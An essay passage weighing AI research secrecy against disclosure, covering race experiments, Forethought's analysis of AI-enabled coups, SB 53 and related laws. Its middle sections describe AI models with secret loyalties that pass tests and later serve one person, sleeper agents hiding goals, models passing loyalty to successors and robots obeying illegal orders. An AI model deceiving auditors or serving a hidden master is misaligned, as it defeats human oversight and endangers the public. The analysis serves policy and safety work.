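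If Kokotajlo is right that rivals are already going as fast as they can, competitors should hardly change what they do when a company announces a new capability. If *Racing to the Precipice* is right, the response should depend on how far apart the rivals are. A leader would cut its safety work when it learns that a rival is close, and feel less pressure to do so when it learns that the rival is far behind.

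After a disclosure such as the loss curves of November 2026, examiners inside the companies could check whether competitors moved computing power from safety to capability research, or spent fewer days testing models before staff used them. But companies choose when to disclose, and may do so just as they are speeding up for other reasons. A law requiring reports on fixed dates would give clearer evidence.

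Testing the AI Futures Project's prediction would require data on what companies spend on different kinds of research. If shared methods remove the reward for racing, companies should spend less on improvements they expect rivals to copy quickly. If they spend just as much, the reward probably comes from something else, such as customers or chips.

A pause would be the best test of trust. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 provides little evidence about trust, because the company was fixing its own problems and had not offered to stay paused if others joined. A company could learn more by pausing for a fixed period, letting outsiders verify the pause, and offering to extend it if its rivals also paused.

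Experiments can help too, although volunteers playing for small sums may not behave like AI companies. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

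Players' caution did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, although the researchers had predicted more caution at the higher risk. Players responded more to each other. An unsafe choice by the opponent raised a player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round by 80% to 90%. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons, and the effect of being ahead was not statistically significant in every analysis.

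Supporters and opponents of disclosure could both cite these results. Publishing methods would help people who are behind to catch up, which might make them less reckless, but it would also remove the lead that makes others careful. The experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have been safer, because players could respond to each other's choices throughout. A new version could hide those choices from half the pairs to test the effect of disclosing progress. Another could let each player's unsafe shortcuts move both players forward, to test whether people still take risks for an advantage they cannot keep.

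## Whether secrecy concentrates power and weakens public control

A close race at least leaves several companies with powerful AI. Supporters of disclosure also fear that a few people could instead get so far ahead that nobody can stop them. This fear helped change Kokotajlo's mind about secrecy, but he says little in his essay about how someone would turn an AI model into political power.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar work through the steps in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI. The report considers AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, able to outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

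Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and any of these people can refuse or expose the plot. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, but even then the leaders had to win those battalions over. Forethought describes three ways AI could let a leader do without such people. The leader could replace staff with AI that obeys only him or her, give AI that others trust a secret loyalty, or keep the most powerful AI for a small group.

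### AI staff who obey one leader

In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a hostile neighbour hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first when they conflict. The robots carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

A company could reveal this kind of loyalty by publishing the model's specification, which describes how the model should behave. Forethought wants users to see the specification of any model they deal with. For AI used by the military or in AI research, it wants several outside parties to see the full version and the public to see a redacted one. Readers would need to know whose orders the model follows and what it does when orders conflict with the law, but not how the company trained it. An auditor would still have to test whether the model behaved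 as described.

Companies can also change a model's behaviour after training by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each request. Stix and colleagues mention that the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer seems to have confirmed this. Users had a chance to notice because Grok 3 was public, but outsiders would have no such chance if a dozen people were using an internal model with a similar instruction. An examiner could check for such instructions by reading a log of changes to the prompt, without learning anything about the company's training methods.

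Disclosure alone may not prevent a concentration of power. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president openly orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential directives first. The media protest and officials resign, but the president goes ahead and the courts give way under pressure. Forethought therefore wants limits on government use of AI written into contracts that a government cannot change on its own. It also wants armies to divide control of their AI so that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

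### Secret loyalties

An AI has a secret loyalty if it has been trained to covertly serve a particular person or group. Such a model would pass its tests and later act for that person or group. Publishing its specification would give people unwarranted confidence, because the specification would be false.

Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them. In 2025 Forethought judged that this deception was still basic and easy to discover. Putting a sophisticated secret loyalty into a leading model would also have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. But a chief executive whose engineers were all AI could ask them to do it with no human witness. Even if the resulting model never left the company, its loyalty could become dangerous much later, because the model could help build the same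 loyalty into its successor, and so on, until the company sold one of the later models to the army.

Much of the evidence of a secret loyalty would be in the company's methods. Creating one might require unusual training data or code, which an auditor could recognise even if the model behaved perfectly. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals and its training data. Ideally they would also see the training code, the code that produced the data, and a history of every change. METR's questionnaire could not have provided this access, but OpenAI's embedded assessors may have some of it.

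Publishing the methods would let more people look for suspicious code. But someone could use the training data to give an AI system a secret loyalty, and most of that data would stay out of direct public view even with total research transparency. An audit with deep access would therefore probably be more useful than publishing the code alone.

The auditors might still fail if the company's AI were better at hiding a loyalty than their own AI was at finding it. Borrowing the company's best model might not help, since it could be loyal to the same person. If several companies had equally capable models, auditors could use one company's model to examine another's. A company with a long lead would be much harder to audit, so secrecy that protects its lead could also weaken the checks on the company.

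Companies could make one useful disclosure without revealing anything about their methods. After training a model, a company can calculate a digital fingerprint of its weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. It could give this fingerprint to several outsiders. If auditors approved a model in March and the army installed it in June, officials could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed the model in between, though they would still have to trust the auditors' judgment.

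### Capabilities that only a few people can use

Someone with exclusive use of a sufficiently powerful model might be able to seize power without making the model secretly loyal to them. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the brain. A president or chief executive with sole use of that system might command more expert labour than everyone who wanted to stop them.

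They could use it to hack into military robots or to plan an election campaign that opponents could not match. They could also build weapons in secret. Building a private army today takes so many workers for so long that someone would notice, but automated laboratories and factories would need hardly any workers.

Outsiders could spot the danger earlier if they knew what the company's internal models could do, who was using them and for what, and how much computing power each project received. An examiner reading these records might notice that one executive was running thousands of copies of a model on a secret project. Forethought proposes showing the details to trusted outsiders and publishing a redacted version. It also suggests having AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

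A company would prevent exclusive access by letting more people use the model, which does not require telling them how it was made. Forethought's advice on how widely to share depends on the capability.

| Capability | Who should have it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and general office work | The public if possible; otherwise many staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Sharing is mostly harmless, but one group could gain a great deal by having it alone |
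| AI research | Employees and auditors | They need it to catch sophisticated secret loyalties |
| Hacking | People securing critical systems first, then others | Defenders need time to repair weaknesses |
| Weapons research | A limited group, overseen by several government bodies | Wide access would help terrorists and hostile states |

These recommendations balance the risk of a coup against the risk of proliferation. Letting several independent, trusted groups use a dangerous model makes it harder for one person to exploit it, without giving terrorists access. This reasoning supports selective access more than publishing methods.

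### A lead that outsiders cannot see

To concentrate power through AI, a small group would first have to get far ahead of everyone else. Stix and colleagues explain how it could do so unnoticed. Companies have usually needed more chips and larger data centers to make much better AI, which outsiders can see. If AI starts finding better algorithms, a company could pull ahead using the chips it already has.

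In one hypothetical scenario, better algorithms normally make AI training three times as efficient each year, but a company's own AI raises this to nine times. The company would then make a year's normal progress in six months. After two years, its training would be 81 times as efficient, compared with nine times for a rival at the normal pace. The company would gain the same advantage over its rival as if it had acquired nine times as many chips, but without building a new data centre that satellites could photograph.

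Stix and colleagues think a company that used its own AI systems as workers could outcompete businesses with human staff in almost any industry. Regulators might be too slow to respond, and the AI workers would not go on strike. All this could happen without the company's leaders planning it. A government could start to depend on the company's internal AI for advice and gradually give the company's owners influence that nobody had voted for.

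The scenario is less convincing if better algorithms depend on large experiments, because a shortage of chips would then slow the company down. Outsiders would almost certainly notice a company taking over several industries, but they could miss the earlier stage, when the company has the capability and has not yet used it much.

Stix and colleagues note that a company might let all its staff use an internal model, or only certain teams or a few leaders. A company could report which of these applied to its best model without helping competitors build a similar one. Stix and colleagues also want companies to set up an internal board to oversee decisions about access. The board could restrain an ambitious employee, but would do less to restrain a chief executive who could replace its members.

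### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, but withheld it from the public. Anthropic said AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants in the programme, called Project Glasswing, included the security company CrowdStrike. They were supposed to use the model to make important software safer before attackers had anything similar.

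Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical improvement in finding them. Even so, giving defenders a head start made sense, because flaws take longer to repair than to exploit. A year earlier, Forethought had recommended a similar approach, with defenders getting access first.

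But restricting the model gave a few organisations exclusive access to one of the capabilities that Forethought associates with coups. Anthropic decided who got protection first, on what terms and for how long. It may have chosen well, but the people affected had no say. A hospital outside the programme, for example, might have remained vulnerable to flaws that participants already knew about.

Project Glasswing concentrated access compared with a public release, but widened it compared with the preceding six weeks, when an early version of the model was in wide use inside Anthropic. By Forethought's reasoning, that internal period was more dangerous than the restricted release. The restriction was also short. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

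Publishing the training methods would not have helped the hospital, which could not have trained such a model, but it would have helped companies and states with large data centres, including hostile ones. Anthropic could have answered the objection better by publishing its criteria for choosing participants and letting independent reviewers see how they used the model. Forethought wants several parties to monitor this kind of work, in case someone finds a flaw and exploits it instead of reporting it. It also wants AI companies to keep these hacking tools away from executives and others well placed to create secret loyalties, though that would be hard to enforce against a chief executive.

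Mythos Preview was far from the systems in Forethought's scenarios. Someone who hacked an army's computers in 2026 would still have had to persuade its soldiers to cooperate.

### Who gains from published methods

If a small group is powerful because it has methods that nobody else knows, publishing them might reduce its power. Bostrom argues that the effect depends on whether computing power or ideas are the bottleneck.

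When everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more. Bostrom points out that many countries have some of it, that money can buy it, and that governments can partly control it. A crucial idea might occur to one small team, so he thinks a single company is more likely to discover a decisive algorithm than to own most of the world's computing power. Publishing algorithms would therefore make a surprise winner less likely and give more influence to those who already have wealth and political power. Whether this is reassuring depends on whether one trusts existing governments more than an AI company.

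Today's leading AI companies already have enormous computing power. Colossus 2 has 14 times as much as Horinger, so it could run about 14 times as many copies of the same model. Forethought warns that sharing a model may not prevent exclusive access if only a few people can afford the computing power to get its best results. Publishing methods would narrow the gap between the largest companies, but a university or a small country would also need computing time. Plan A tries to provide some by selling time in research datacentres to the public.

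If a lack of ideas is what limits AI progress, publication could help a small group seize control, since the group might only have to add one last idea to everyone else's work. Under secrecy, each group has to make every important discovery itself, which gives large groups a disproportionate advantage.

Suppose one laboratory has 100 researchers and 20 others have five each. If a laboratory's chance of winning is proportional to its size, the large one wins half the time. If the chance is proportional to the square of its size, the large one wins about 95% of the time. Publishing methods could move the world from the second case towards the first, making it more likely that a five-person team ends up with decisive power. Such a team would probably answer to fewer people than a large company or national project would.

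### When many powers cannot agree

Even if publication did disperse power, the result might not be safe. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with one coordinated decision-making body at the highest level. That body could be a dictatorship, or it could represent a great many people. Someone can therefore oppose rule by a small group and still want a singleton, but Bostrom expects openness to make both less likely.

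He worries that independent powers could not prevent outcomes that most of them disliked. In one example, AI workers are capable of suffering, and their owners keep making copies until another copy would earn only what it costs to run. A country that passed laws to protect these workers might lose the business to another country, because software is easy to move. Every country might prefer a world with protections, but none could create it alone.

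Bostrom thinks the political effects of a closer race are probably bad on balance for someone who mainly wants to prevent a permanent catastrophe. Forethought worries more about a single project. It accepts that centralising AI development could reduce racing and improve security, but recommends against it unless it is needed to reduce other risks. Both would welcome more openness about what AI can do and what its developers plan. They differ mainly on how many independent powers the world should have, and neither says how many would be enough to prevent a coup but few enough to agree on rules.

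### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Its fullest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| What the company must provide | Who sees it | When |
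|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | The public, with redactions | Reviewed yearly; important changes published within 30 days |
| A report on each new model, summarising its risk assessments | The public, with redactions | By the time other people can use the model |
| Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
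| Reports of critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

SB 53 does not require companies to publish their training methods, and it lets them remove trade secrets from the documents they do publish. They must explain the general nature of each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

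The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no public report. Stix and colleagues found several definitions that could cover internal use among more than 20 American and European laws and bills. California deals with internal use mainly through the confidential summaries. The bill's August 2025 draft may have gone further, since Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists one of its sections under the heading "Internal use assessment publication".

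California also dropped an audit requirement. Under an earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, outside auditors would have checked each year whether developers were following their own safety rules, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires companies to explain their approach to using outside assessors and how much those assessors contributed.

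SB 53 also does little to address coups. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A bloodless coup by a chief executive using an obedient model might meet none of these conditions. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Companies could assess the risk of a coup anyway, but the law does not clearly require it.

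New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit that only checked a company's paperwork against its promises would be unlikely to find a secret loyalty in a model. To find one, auditors would need to examine the model and its training data.

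The European Union asks for more information about methods, but mostly in confidence. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies that sign the whole code agree to record how they designed and trained a model, and the EU's AI Office can ask for these records. For the most powerful models, they also send the office a risk report before putting the model on the European market, usually with an assessment by independent evaluators. They report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public gets at most summaries of the risk reports.

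Stix and colleagues think the AI Act could also cover models that a company uses only internally, because the Act applies to systems supplied "for own use". A company could dispute this interpretation. The code's risk report is tied to the European market, so a company that used its best model only internally might not have to submit one.

### When information leads to action

CNBC reported that, within days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary met the heads of major American banks to discuss the model's cyber risks. The officials could call a meeting quickly, and the banks could repair their systems. For this, both needed to know what the model could do, but not how Anthropic had trained it.

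A California official who reads a worrying summary about an internal model cannot use SB 53 to order the company to stop using the model. A company that reports a danger honestly and follows its own framework has complied with the law, even if the danger is severe.

The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The law lets state officials send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. From 2027 the public will get an annual report on incidents, without the companies' names. SB 53 therefore sends some of the most relevant information about secret power to a small office that can do little with it.

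The summaries still have some value. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so each summary gives investigators an account they could later check against the company's records. But the information could soon be out of date. If training efficiency grew ninefold a year, as in Stix and colleagues' example, it would rise 73% between one quarterly summary and the next.

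Stix and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement for new chemicals. An American company that wants to test one in a limited market must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical will not pose an unreasonable risk. It must then stay within the quantity and the number of exposed people it declared. The company has a reason to give the agency good evidence because it needs permission to proceed. A similar rule for internal AI would be much more burdensome than a reporting requirement, and the agency enforcing it would need staff who could judge a new model quickly.

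Public disclosure lets employees object, customers leave, and legislators hold hearings, without relying on a single agency to act. These responses take time, so both public and confidential reports would be more useful if a law named in advance the findings that would trigger an inspection or a pause.

### Telling the government

Forethought lists heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, even though governments are the obvious check on a powerful AI company. If a company tells only the president's staff about a decisive new capability, the few additional people who know about it include those who command the army.

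Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities makes nationalisation more likely, because officials can see when and where they would need to step in. Openness about science and code has the opposite effect, since it spreads AI development across more groups and countries and leaves less for any one government to seize. Publishing methods has this advantage over confidential audits.

Forethought argues that a single national project would be dangerous because no other developer would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its models. The government and the army would depend on one supplier, so the same hidden loyalty could affect all their AI. If a government creates such a project, Forethought wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and suggests letting several companies sell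 access to the project's models.

Forethought proposes that private companies confidentially report important information to the executive branch, legislators from every major party, a significant number of their own employees and independent auditors. The auditors would check that the information was accurate and the redactions were justified. Adding recipients makes leaks more likely, but a leaked list of who uses an internal model would help a rival much less than a leaked training method.

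A president or chief executive determined to seize power could try to cancel these arrangements. Forethought replies that many people would take power only if given an easy opportunity, and that a leader who abolished an established check would face resistance from everyone who relied on it. Stopping a regular report would itself be a warning to its readers. Companies and governments would therefore have to make such reports routine before AI was powerful enough to give anyone a reason to stop them.
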